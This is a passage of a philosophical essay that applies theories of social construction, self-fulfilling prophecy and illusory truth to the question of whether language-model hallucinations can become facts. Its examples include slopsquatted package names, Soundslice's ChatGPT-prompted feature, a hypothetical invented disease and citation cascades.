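In a bank run, the belief comes true as stated. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, describes a process with a less predictable result. Experts classify people to help or control them, and the people change in response, so the classification no longer quite fits. Hacking calls this the looping effect and the people "moving targets". Sometimes the process produces a kind of person who, in a certain sense, didn't exist before, which he calls "making up people".

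His best-known example is multiple personality. Hacking (1992) recounts in *Severals* that the evidence before the 1970s consisted of some 19th-century anecdotes, a few cases in France after 1875, and a few more in America. From about 1972, North America had what one psychiatrist called an epidemic. The doctors who treated "Eve", the subject of a 1957 book and film, had found three personalities in her. She later rejected those doctors and joined the new movement. By then, Hacking writes, she had 22 personalities and memories of child abuse, and was giving lectures.

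The loop begins, roughly, with a diagnosis and a picture of the typical patient. Patients learn this picture from therapists, films and each other, and some grow into it, often sincerely. But they also develop in ways nobody expected, so clinicians revise the picture, and the next patients learn the new version. According to Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, practitioners had identified hundreds or thousands of cases of multiple personality disorder by the late 1980s. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association redefined the condition as dissociative identity disorder, and recorded cases fell sharply.

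Hacking calls such a class an interactive kind, because its members can learn how others classify them and change their behavior in response. Quarks are an indifferent kind, because they can't be aware of how they are classified, although physicists' ideas about quarks may lead them to do things to quarks.

Some of Hacking's other examples are harder to interpret. *Hacking and Human Kinds* (Lambert, 2006) retells his history of the concept of child abuse, which took its present form only around 1961. American agencies counted a few thousand reports when they began to keep records, and in less than twenty years the figure had passed a million. The new concept clearly changed what people noticed and reported. A loop in the full sense would also require it to have changed what adults did to children, and the figures don't show how far it did.

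Critics have objected that looping isn't unique to people. When doctors identify a bacterium and treat it with an antibiotic, resistant strains survive, and the old description of the bacterium goes out of date. Hacking's defenders can answer that the bacteria respond to the drug, not the description. This is true, but a difference in mechanism doesn't show that human kinds are beyond ordinary scientific study. The philosopher Richard Boyd, whose argument Lambert discusses, holds that a science can affect the things it studies and still discover truths about them.

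Another objection is that the loop is often too weak to change the category. Tsou (2025) grants that people diagnosed with depression may come to express it differently, for instance in terms of guilt if that is the prevailing stereotype, but he denies that feedback generally makes human classifications unstable. According to Martínez's summary in *Debates and Developments after the Work of Ian Hacking* (2026), Tsou argues that psychiatrists would have to revise a category only if the label changed many people's behaviour substantially and in the same direction. Multiple personality may meet that condition, but Tsou thinks few other diagnoses do. If a disorder has a stable biological basis, patients' reactions to the label may change how they talk about the disorder without changing its other features.

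Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, applies Hacking's loops to new categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists. She argues that language models take part in these loops directly, both as things that people classify and as classifiers of people. She bases this on how the models behave and sets aside whether they have minds. Jennifer Jill Fellows takes nearly the opposite view in an article that Martínez describes. Fellows argues that such devices belong to an indifferent kind that designers have made to look interactive, so using them changes people but not the devices. Developers do change their products in response to what users expect, but that loop runs through the developers and doesn't settle whether the product itself participates.

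### How a habit becomes the way things are

Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann (1966), in *The Social Construction of Reality*, explain how an institution can grow out of habits even when nobody sets out to found one, as nobody does in Merton's queue or Hacking's clinics. They imagine two people, A and B, from different societies who start to live together. Each notices what the other does repeatedly and begins to expect it. If A usually fishes and B usually cooks, each soon counts on the other to do it, and "what A does" becomes a role that someone else could fill.

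At this stage the arrangement is still fragile. A and B remember how it began, so they know they could change it tomorrow. Then they have children. The children never saw the arrangement begin and had no say in it, so to them fishing and cooking are simply how people live. When they ask why, the parents have to give reasons, which Berger and Luckmann call legitimation. Because the children don't remember the arrangement's original purpose, they have less reason to follow it, and the parents also have to correct those who don't conform. By explaining and enforcing the rules, the parents themselves come to see the rules as more solid.

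This fills a gap in Searle's account. Most people who accept money, marriage or a national border were born after these institutions were in place, and they accept them largely because they have never seriously considered anything else. Searle's term "collective acceptance" can make this sound like an agreement. This also explains why an institution may not suffer much when the reasons people give for it are false. The reasons came later than the practice, so the practice doesn't necessarily depend on them.

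### Caused by society or defined by it

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes two senses of "socially constructed". Something is causally constructed if social factors helped create or shape it, and constitutively constructed if a correct definition of it has to mention social factors. Pugs are causally constructed because breeders gave them their flat faces, but a vet can describe a pug's anatomy without mentioning breeders. Landlords are constitutively constructed because a definition of "landlord" has to mention property and rent.

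Haslanger applies the constitutive sense to gender. On her account, very roughly, a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate because they take her real or imagined bodily features as signs of a female role in reproduction. Being a woman is then a social position, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a purely biological fact. One objection is that a woman who escaped subordination would no longer count as a woman. Haslanger replies that she is proposing a definition that picks out an injustice, not reporting how people ordinarily use the word.

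In *Categories We Live By* (2018), the Icelandic philosopher Ásta explains how people get into such positions by comparing social categories to an umpire's calls in baseball. The umpire tries to see whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but if no one can review the call, the pitch is a strike because he called it one, even if the ball missed. Similarly, people try to detect a feature in someone, such as ancestry or sex, and confer a status by treating the person as having it. This status affects what the person can do in that setting, even if they lack the feature. For example, someone whom everyone at a workplace takes to belong to a certain race gets the treatment that goes with it, whatever their ancestry.

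In *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016), Ron Mallon uses common knowledge to explain why these statuses persist. Everyone in a community knows the standard beliefs about a category, and knows that the others know them. This gives even people who reject the beliefs a reason to act on them. For example, an employer with no racial prejudice may still refuse to hire Black sales staff if he expects his customers to stay away. The customers may be no more prejudiced than he is and only assume that other customers are.

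### False beliefs with real effects

Race is the clearest case in which a category has real effects although the beliefs behind it are false. Hull's *Race and the Problem of Empty Concept Dependency* describes a dispute between philosophers who hold that races exist as social constructions and others who hold that there are no races, only "racialized groups". Both sides agree that people treated certain groups as though they were fairly uniform and differed from others in deep, heritable ways, and that this treatment turned them into real social groups.

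Merton traced the process in American trade unions. After the First World War, white unionists kept Black workers out on the grounds that they were strikebreakers who would undercut wages. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. The unionists then cited this strikebreaking as proof. Merton concluded that the unionists had reversed cause and effect, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions began to admit Black workers.

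The effect makes only part of the original belief true. The unionists believed that Black workers were incorrigibly opposed to unions, which was false throughout. But the observable part of the belief came true when many Black workers broke strikes, and the unionists took this as evidence for the rest. Merton makes the same point about schools. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, and one of its politicians then cited the small number of Black doctors as evidence that Black people were inferior.

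Biggs doubts that these are pure self-fulfilling prophecies. White officials might have refused to pay for equal schools even if they had come to believe that Black children were equally able. If so, the belief was a rationalisation of hatred and fear, and changing it alone would have changed nothing. Merton partly anticipated this objection. He had little faith in educational campaigns against prejudice, partly because the teachers shared it, and he thought prejudices died out when institutions stopped supporting them.

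### Recessions and cocktail parties

Searle's theory fits money well, but it does not fit every social category. Thomasson pointed out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody thinks it is or has the concept of a recession. Likewise, a population can be bigoted without anyone in it having the concept of bigotry. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, Khalidi (2015) sorts social categories by whether the category depends on people having a concept of it, and whether each instance depends on someone recognising it.

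| Example | Must people have the concept? | Must someone recognise each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | no | no |
| Money, war | yes | no |
| Prime minister, permanent resident | yes | yes |

Searle later accepted that recessions exist whether or not anyone has beliefs about them, but he called them "systematic fallouts" of institutions, such as money, that do depend on acceptance. That seems right for recessions, but Khalidi leaves open whether it holds for every social category that can exist without anyone having beliefs about it.

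Khalidi also thinks Searle overstates the power of acceptance in more familiar cases. Searle imagines a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz. It still isn't a war, he argues, because nobody thinks it is one. Khalidi replies that the guests could all insist it was a cocktail party and all be wrong, and a judge could correctly conclude that it was a brawl. Some categories depend on what actually happens, such as how many people fight and for how long, and agreement can't override that. A prime minister, however, holds office because the right officials followed the right procedure, and they could be wrong about little else.

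### What keeps a category going

Recessions aside, the theories describe different categories but much the same conditions for sustaining them. Biggs gives a small-scale example of all of these conditions from William Foote Whyte's 1943 study of a street gang. When the gang went bowling together, a member's rank predicted his score.

For this to happen, the members first had to share the idea that certain people were good bowlers and others weren't. An opinion that one of them kept to himself would have had no effect. They also had to act on the idea together, since one heckler probably can't ruin a game. This took little organisation in the gang, because each member knew the ranking and could see how the others behaved.

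The group also penalized low-ranking members for doing well. When one started to bowl well, the others, especially those near the bottom themselves, deliberately distracted him. Elsewhere the incentive may be a reward, such as the lecture circuit that was open to Eve, or the disadvantage of being the only one to behave differently. For example, a shopkeeper who stops believing in money still has to take it if he wants customers.

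Finally, the results seemed to confirm the idea. Each evening's scores matched the ranking, so nobody had a reason to question it. This kind of confirmation is sound for money, since a bill that the grocer accepts really is money. The gang's scores were real too, but they depended on the heckling, and perhaps on the nerves of a man who expected to do badly, as well as on his skill. Some of the low-ranking members were considerably better when they bowled alone.

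## Which falsehoods can become true by being accepted

A false rumour can close a bank, and a gang's opinion of its bowlers can show up in their scores. It's tempting to conclude that a language model's inventions could become facts in much the same way:

1. Language models produce fluent falsehoods.
2. People come to accept some of these falsehoods after meeting them often enough.
3. Institutions such as journals, insurers and courts act on what people accept.
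4. What institutions accept and act on is a social fact.
5. So a hallucination can become a fact.

Even if everything about models, people and institutions in the first three premises is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the fourth premise has two meanings. Suppose the island's tourist office believes the restaurant's chatbot and prints 19:40 on its posters as the time of the last ferry. The hotels copy the posters, and the taxi drivers plan their evenings around them. It is then a social fact that the island treats 19:40 as the departure time, and the hotels sell more rooms because of it. In this sense the premise is true, but it only shows that a hallucination can become something that institutions treat as a fact. To reach the conclusion, the premise would have to mean that whatever institutions treat as a fact is one. That is false, since the boat still leaves at 18:40. (The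 Thomas theorem invites the same slip, although it calls only the consequences real.)

The stronger meaning does hold for facts that depend on acceptance, such as the fact that a slip of card is a ferry ticket, but it matters who accepts them. If a chatbot tells passengers that a library card is valid on the ferry, and they all believe it, the card isn't a ticket until the ferry company honours it.

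A false claim can also come true because someone acts on it. The ferry company might notice the crowd on the quay every evening and put on a boat at 19:40. The islanders' belief would have given the company a reason to add the boat, but the boat itself would make the claim true. The claim would be true only from that day on, so it was still false when the guest slept on the quay the week before.

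### A paper that nobody wrote

According to the hedgehog reference, two researchers published a certain paper in a certain journal and year. Suppose that 300 articles cite it, a database lists it with a citation count, and a town council relies on it to ban bell-ringing after dark. The database entry, the count and the ban would be real, but the researchers would still not have written the paper. Likewise, a court that relies on an invented case may issue a binding ruling, but no earlier court decided that case.

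Someone could write a paper with that title now, but the reference would still be wrong because it gives other authors and an earlier year. Even if the two named researchers recorded hedgehogs near a church and published in the same journal, theirs would be a new study. If it supported the findings that the 300 articles had credited to the earlier reference, it would do so by chance.

### The coati's other name

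False claims about what people call something can become true more easily, because people who accept them may start using the name. The coati, a relative of the raccoon, lives in the Americas. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati to say it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up as a joke, after he and his brother saw coatis in Brazil and took them for aardvarks. No language model was involved, but a model might produce the same sort of claim, specific and plausible with no source. The name stayed in the article for almost six years, and several British newspapers and books from two university presses repeated it. In May 2014 The New Yorker exposed the joke, and Wikipedia's editors removed the name.

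Wikipedia editors then disagreed on the article's discussion page about whether to restore the name "Brazilian aardvark". One asked the others not to restore it without a source from before 2008. Another replied that people on the internet now did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so the article should include the name and explain that someone had made it up. A source from before 2008 would show that the name is older than Breves's joke, but it isn't needed to show that people use the name today.

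In 2010 The Independent described the coati as "also known as the Brazilian aardvark", repeating Breves's false report of what other people called it. The Daily Express used the name itself when it told readers that there were about ten Brazilian aardvarks in Cumbria. Using the name makes the report true once enough people do it, but repeating the report doesn't. Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark* also quotes a 2013 headline about an escaped coati from a local paper in Buckinghamshire, "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow". legost.in's *Brazilian aardvark*, which takes its data from Wiktionary, defines the term simply as a noun for the coati and notes that some people kept using it after 2014.

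"Brazilian aardvark" is probably now a rare and slightly silly name for the coati, though there is no exact number of speakers at which an invented word becomes a name, and some of the later uses come from people retelling the hoax. The name's spread did not make coatis more closely related to aardvarks, and Breves's claim that people already used the name was still false when he wrote it.

### Packages that someone registers

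Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, so an attacker can register a name that a model has recommended and upload malicious code under it. Programmers who follow the model's advice will then install that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

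In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, "react-codeshift", to a batch of 47 generated instruction files for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by following such files. The name seems to be a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Someone had published the batch in October 2025, apparently without checking it. Other people copied the files, mostly by duplicating the whole project, until 237 collections of code on GitHub contained instructions to run react-codeshift. The package did not exist until 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

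Registration works much like Searle's rules for money. Under npm's rules, whatever someone uploads under an unclaimed name counts as the package of that name. Copying the false instruction 237 times had not created a package. The instruction only supplied a name that someone could register under those rules, which programmers had accepted long before.

Only part of the falsehood came true. Eriksen's package exists but is empty, whereas the files describe a tool that updates old code written for React, a popular library for building web pages. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, he recorded between one and four a day. He thinks these came from agents trying to follow the files, which is plausible, but he shows only five days of data, and the numbers are very small.

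Few invented package names are later registered. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references in their answers were to packages that didn't exist. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 different invented names, or about 1%. One of the 25 contained malware and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, and some may belong to people who, like Eriksen, wanted to keep attackers away.

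All five models had invented 104 of the names, and Churilov's list of them was accidentally public for most of that time. Someone registered one of them, again about 1%, which suggests that wide acceptance among models, even with publicity, is not enough to bring packages into existence. However, the groups were small, and the study could reliably have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%.

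A package that exists can also be removed. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had removed by the time of the check. A package may also exist without being the one the programmer needs. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested two Llama models with a program that flags suspicious package names, and 90 of its 179 flags were for names already registered on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The evidence is weak, because the program assessed registered packages mainly by how many maintainers they listed and whether they linked to a GitHub page. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for "pil", a name that correct code uses to load a real image package called Pillow, so many of these flags may not have marked hallucinations.

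### The feature that Soundslice built

Soundslice made a chatbot's false claim true more completely, by adding the feature the chatbot had described. Its website turns photographs of sheet music into playable, editable music. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the site's failed uploads. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. ChatGPT was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played, but the site had never been able to read it.

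The company considered posting notices telling people to ignore ChatGPT, but instead built an importer and changed the site's text to mention it. Holovaty believes this was the first time a company had added a feature because ChatGPT had hallucinated it, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* also suggests it may have been.

For months, users had believed that the feature existed, and their uploads had failed. If Soundslice had chosen the notices, those users would have held the same belief for the same reason, and it would have stayed false. Merton's bank, by contrast, couldn't decide to have enough cash for everyone in the queue. The Soundslice case is still a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, but not in Biggs's stricter sense, because Holovaty knew that ChatGPT's claim had led to the feature and not the other way round.

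He was glad to have added something useful but felt that the company's "hand was forced in a weird way", and he wondered whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation. The importer had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, so the falsehood changed what the company worked on. It could have this effect because the feature was feasible and fitted the product. If ChatGPT's false claim had been that Soundslice could play a lost Bach cantata, the company would have had to put up the notices.

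### An invented disease with a billing code

A disease is a harder case because the word "disease" can mean either a condition of the body or an entry in an official list. Suppose a chatbot tells a tired office worker that she has Pellam syndrome, in which an inflamed Pellam gland, behind the left ear, causes tiredness, headaches and ringing in the ears. No such gland exists. (The experiment with an invented eye condition, bixonimania, tested how far a fiction like this can spread.) Other chatbots and a few articles repeat the claim, and eventually the health ministry gives the syndrome a billing code, which insurers use to identify what they are paying for. Clinics open, and some doctors specialise in the syndrome. Forty thousand people receive the diagnosis, and many begin to call themselves Pellam patients.

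Much of this would be real in the way money is. The billing code would exist because the ministry adopted it, and doctors could apply the diagnosis correctly or incorrectly by the ministry's criteria. The specialists would earn real salaries. The forty thousand would be a real group, with its own charity and complaints about insurers. Their tiredness was real before anyone named it. But there would still be no such gland behind the ear, so its inflammation could not be making anyone tired.

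If "Pellam syndrome" means an inflamed Pellam gland, she doesn't have it, and neither do the other patients. But the ministry might later redefine the syndrome as those three symptoms lasting for three months, whatever their cause. She would then have it. Changing what the words mean would make a new claim true, but the chatbot's original claim would still be false. People could easily miss the change, because the name and the code would stay the same, and they might take the official listing as proof that the gland exists.

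The patients might also change. Those who read that ringing ears are typical may begin to notice and report ringing, much as the patients Hacking described learned what multiple personality was supposed to look like. After some years, the three symptoms might really occur together more often in diagnosed people than before. The chatbot's description of a typical patient would then be more accurate, and the specialists could cite this as evidence for the gland. Meanwhile, a patient whose tiredness came from iron deficiency might go untreated for years.

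If the ministry withdrew the code, doctors could no longer make the official diagnosis, though the patients might keep the name and go on meeting. Their records would still correctly show that a doctor had once diagnosed them.

### The comparison with race and gender

Race and gender also combine real social positions with false beliefs:

| | What people create by acting on the category | What exists anyway | What remains false |
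|---|---|---|---|
| Pellam syndrome | a diagnosis, specialists, a group of patients | tiredness, headaches, ringing ears | that an inflamed gland causes them |
| Race | groups that others treat differently | differences in ancestry and appearance | that deep, inherited differences in character or ability separate the groups |
| Gender | social roles and unequal positions | differences in reproductive anatomy | that their bodies make women unfit for, say, law or mathematics |

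In all three cases the groups continue to exist after the belief is refuted. Proving that race has no biological essence does not by itself help a Black applicant whom an employer turns away. The philosophers' dispute over whether there are races or only racialized groups also resembles the question about the office worker, since it depends on whether the meaning of "race" includes the false claim of a biological essence.

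The comparison has limits. No office can abolish race the way a ministry can delete a billing code, because people confer race on each other in everyday dealings, as Ásta describes. The office worker sought an explanation and could keep her diagnosis to herself, while most people can't refuse the race or gender that others assign to them. The chatbot gained nothing from the Pellam gland, but employers, officials and white workers often gained from racial beliefs. This is another reason to share Biggs's doubt that correcting such a belief would be enough.

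Gender is less similar than race. It has no single false claim like the one about the gland, and differences in reproduction would remain if every false belief about women disappeared. Whether gender would also remain is disputed, and on Haslanger's definition it would depend on whether women's subordination continued. The comparison therefore shows that a social group can be real even when the beliefs about it are false, but it doesn't show that race or gender began as something like a hallucination.

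### When a model's wording becomes the rule

The ministry's redefinition of Pellam syndrome changed the meaning of a term, and language models could influence changes like that without stating anything false. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call the process recursive semantic normalization. A model generates a phrasing, and people accept, edit or reject it. Some phrasings stay in use, and people draw on them when writing or judging later texts. This can happen whether or not developers train later models on the result. In Liapis and Panagopoulos's account, a phrasing becomes a norm only through what people and institutions do with it, and the model itself has no authority over language.

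Liapis and Panagopoulos name three signs that a phrasing has become a norm. People correct those who depart from it, they expect each other to use it, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes. In their hypothetical example, teachers adopt generated phrases for their feedback and later put them into the marking scheme, so that students lose marks for writing differently. By these signs, "Brazilian aardvark" never became a norm. Newspapers used it and a dictionary lists it, but no editor would correct "coati" to "Brazilian aardvark".

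They also argue that a small influence can add up if it continues. A simple formula shows how. Let $x_t$ be the share of documents in some field that use a certain phrasing in round $t$. In each round, writers take a fraction $u$ of the new documents from models, which use the phrasing with frequency $m$, and otherwise repeat the habits of the round before:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-u)\,x_t + u\,m$$

With invented values of $x_0 = 10\%$, $m = 60\%$ and $u = 2\%$, the share rises to 11% after one round and about 42% after fifty. The formula leaves out the fact that people sometimes tire of a phrase. The word "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts after people publicised it as a sign of ChatGPT.

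These are arguments, and Liapis and Panagopoulos describe their paper as conceptual. The evidence they review is strongest for individual words. According to one estimate they cite, writers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases was written with the help of models. A preprint reports that words typical of chatbots have become more frequent in unscripted speech. These findings suggest that people take up generated language and keep using it, but a word can become more common without changing its meaning.

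Evidence on how writers frame an issue comes from single-session experiments. In one, people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate shifted their own stated opinions. For changes in concepts and definitions, which include the Pellam case, Liapis and Panagopoulos list the evidence as "None yet; hypothesis". They also know of no systematic evidence for the three signs of a norm. To get such evidence, researchers will also have to estimate how the language would have changed without the models.

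Even good evidence of this kind would support only a small part of the argument that hallucinations can become facts. If every journal in a field requires a certain phrase, the journals can't be wrong that it is required, but a sentence containing it can still be false. Liapis and Panagopoulos are more concerned that people will lose track of where a phrase came from. Once a writer adopts a model's wording, readers judge it as the writer's own, and if several writers have adopted it from the same model, a reader may mistake them for independent sources.

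## How repetition comes to pass for confirmation

Suppose a reader finds the hedgehog paper cited in five articles. The five articles are stronger evidence than one only if some of the writers checked that the paper exists. If they all copied the reference, the evidence is no stronger, but the claim is now familiar and appears to have more support. Either change can lead people to accept it.

### Familiar statements seem truer

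Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate their confidence in 60 plausible but obscure statements, such as the false claim that only technically advanced societies have divorce. There were three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared in all three. People grew more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not in the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

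The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. The habit has some basis, since fluency and truth often go together in daily life, as Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In their experiments, trivia statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, with up to 27 repetitions.

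Repetition can make a false claim seem more true even to people who know the facts. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this with claims like "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". They found the effect in participants who knew better, and their statistical model suggested that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge. The participants didn't necessarily come to believe the claims, since a repeated claim can seem a little less absurd and still seem false.

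The effect is also fairly small. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For news headlines the effect was only 0.17, or about 55%. However, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found an effect when people rated statements a month after first seeing them.

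When people only read or heard the statements the first time, the effect of repetition was 0.47. When they also had to judge whether each one was true, it was 0.10, which is compatible with no effect. Rewording a statement before repeating it didn't reliably weaken the effect, although few studies had tried this.

This matters for chatbots, which rarely repeat a claim word for word. Someone who skims a generated summary for another purpose is probably more susceptible than someone who stops to ask whether it is right. But this is an extrapolation, because Ye and colleagues sort the material in these experiments into standard statements, headlines and claims, with no separate category for AI-written text. A direct answer to a user's own question might also affect belief differently from a line in a list of trivia.

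### What a correction leaves behind

Corrections can reverse the effect. In some of the experiments that Ye and colleagues reviewed, researchers signalled during the first session that certain statements were false. On average, participants later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Telling people at the end of the session which statements had been false seemed to work especially well, but only seven results support this, and participants in an experiment can hardly miss the correction. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference.

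A person can also accept a correction and still reason from the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read a story about a warehouse fire that mentions paint stored in a cupboard, and then learn that the cupboard was empty. When asked later why the smoke was so thick, some still mention the paint, even if they remember the correction. One explanation is that the correction leaves the fire without a cause. People rely less on the paint if the correction supplies another cause, such as arson.

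A false reference might leave the same kind of gap. Suppose a town councillor cites a paper to blame church bells for a fall in hedgehog numbers, then learns that the paper doesn't exist. She still has no other explanation for the fall, and the correction hasn't shown that bells are harmless, so she may stop citing the paper but still believe the theory.

### Five articles and one source

To see how much the councillor's five articles should have persuaded her, suppose she first gave the theory a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an article supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the theory is true as if it is false. The first article should then triple her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

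If she treats the other four as independent, she triples the odds for each of them too:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^5 = 27, \qquad \frac{27}{27+1}\approx 96\%$$

A reader who gives a theory a 25% chance of being true after one article might raise that to 50% after a second, 75% after a third and 90% after a fourth. But if the other writers copied the first article, theirs would have appeared whether or not the theory was true, and she should have stayed at 25%.

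Repetition is some evidence for a theory if the writers who repeat it check it first. Suppose each of the four later writers tests the theory separately and would drop it half the time if it were false, but never if it were true. Each article then doubles the odds that the theory is true, and the councillor should end up about 84% confident in it. She can't tell from a list of references which of these situations she is in. She would have to know how likely the theory was to be repeated in all four articles if it were false.

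### Following the people ahead

The councillor mistakenly counts one source five times. A group can also settle on a falsehood even when all its members reason sensibly, through what economists call an information cascade.

In a simple model, people in a queue announce one at a time whether they think a claim is true. Before anyone speaks, the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and hears the earlier announcements but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own hint.

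The first person announces what their hint suggests. The second person does the same, because a hint that disagrees with the first announcement only produces a tie. If the first two announcements agree, the third person has two hints on one side and at most one on the other. They therefore follow the first two, whatever their own hint suggests. Everyone after them is in the same position, and a cascade has begun. If the first two announcements disagree, the hints cancel out and the process restarts with the next pair.

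A pair is wrong together with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and right together with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Since split pairs only delay the outcome, the chance that the cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 16\%$$

A longer queue doesn't help, because nobody's hint affects their announcement once the cascade has started. If 25 people each voted by their own hint without hearing the others, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

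The hundredth person may hear ninety or more people agree, but that agreement carries only as much information as two hints. In theory, this makes a cascade fragile. If someone known to have looked the matter up announces a different answer, the people after them should follow it. In practice, those people may not hear about it or may have reasons to stay with the crowd.

### Citations without data

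Both problems existed in science before chatbots. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they made about it.

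Ten of the papers had experimental data on whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in the muscle. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of the four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in all and found no affected fibres in 28. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Nobody refuted the other six, but later writers mostly ignored them, including the laboratory that had produced two of them.

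Review articles helped repetition pass for confirmation. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive citation paths, or chains of papers each citing the next, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. Paths multiply quickly because a new paper that cites one well-connected review adds a path to every paper that review cites, directly or indirectly, so the total doesn't measure how much evidence there was.

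Later papers also stated some claims more firmly than their sources had. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found biased or invented support of this kind in eight of nine funded grant proposals.

Greenberg considers it possible that the field was in an information cascade. The fit isn't exact, because people in a cascade can't see each other's private evidence, whereas the evidence against this claim was in print. But an author who relied on the reviews wouldn't have known about it. Researchers also had an incentive to repeat the claim, since funding agencies favour proposals built on accepted hypotheses. Greenberg didn't test the claim experimentally, so his study shows that the belief had poor support, not that it was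 false.

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They examined 3,693 documents that made these claims or were cited for them. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document with no supporting data, and many of those documents didn't contain the figure at all. At least six authors cited a United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

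When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from available data, they got 18% to 50% for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45% to 90% for water. Both of the widely cited figures could therefore be right, but the citations made them seem more precise than they were. Repetition didn't always make the claims firmer, since uncertain statements became definite along about 9% of the citation paths and the reverse happened along about 8%. The World Bank has used the 70% figure to argue for moving water from farms to cities and industry, so a figure can have more influence than its evidence justifies, even if it is right.

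### A publisher's template and an encyclopedia

Citations can accumulate even when nobody believes the claim. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated a nonexistent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two others. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, but 398 publications in the Web of Science, a citation database, cited it.

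Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and most of those appeared in Elsevier's Procedia series. The series template ended with the sample reference, and some authors apparently forgot to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to give an imaginary paper more citations than many researchers ever receive.

Harzing and Kroonenberg could read 12 of the 20 most cited papers that listed the reference. Eight of the 12 cited it to support statements on unrelated subjects. Harzing and Kroonenberg suspect that it was attached to the wrong sentences because of numbered references, perhaps combined with a software bug.

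Newspapers in several countries reported the story. Two years later, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the count had passed 500. Yearly citations had fallen, largely because Elsevier had stopped publishing the two conference series that produced most of them, but citations in journal articles had not. This persistence differs from the continued influence effect, because the authors who left the reference in had probably never heard the correction.

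In these cases the support at least runs in one direction, from later papers back to earlier ones. In circular sourcing, a claim seems to be supported by sources that copied it from the text now citing them. The coati's invented name, "Brazilian aardvark", shows how this can happen. Once newspapers had repeated the name, a Wikipedia editor could cite one of them for it. A reader who checked the footnote would find a respectable publication that agreed with the article, but the newspaper's only evidence might be an earlier version of the same article.

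An editor on the coati article's discussion page on Wikipedia asked for a source from before 2008, because anything older than the joke couldn't have come from it. The test worked because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every change, so editors could find the day the name first appeared. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so if a journalist took a name from a chatbot and a website took it from the journalist, the earliest public source would be the journalist's article, which would look like the origin.

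### When language models agree

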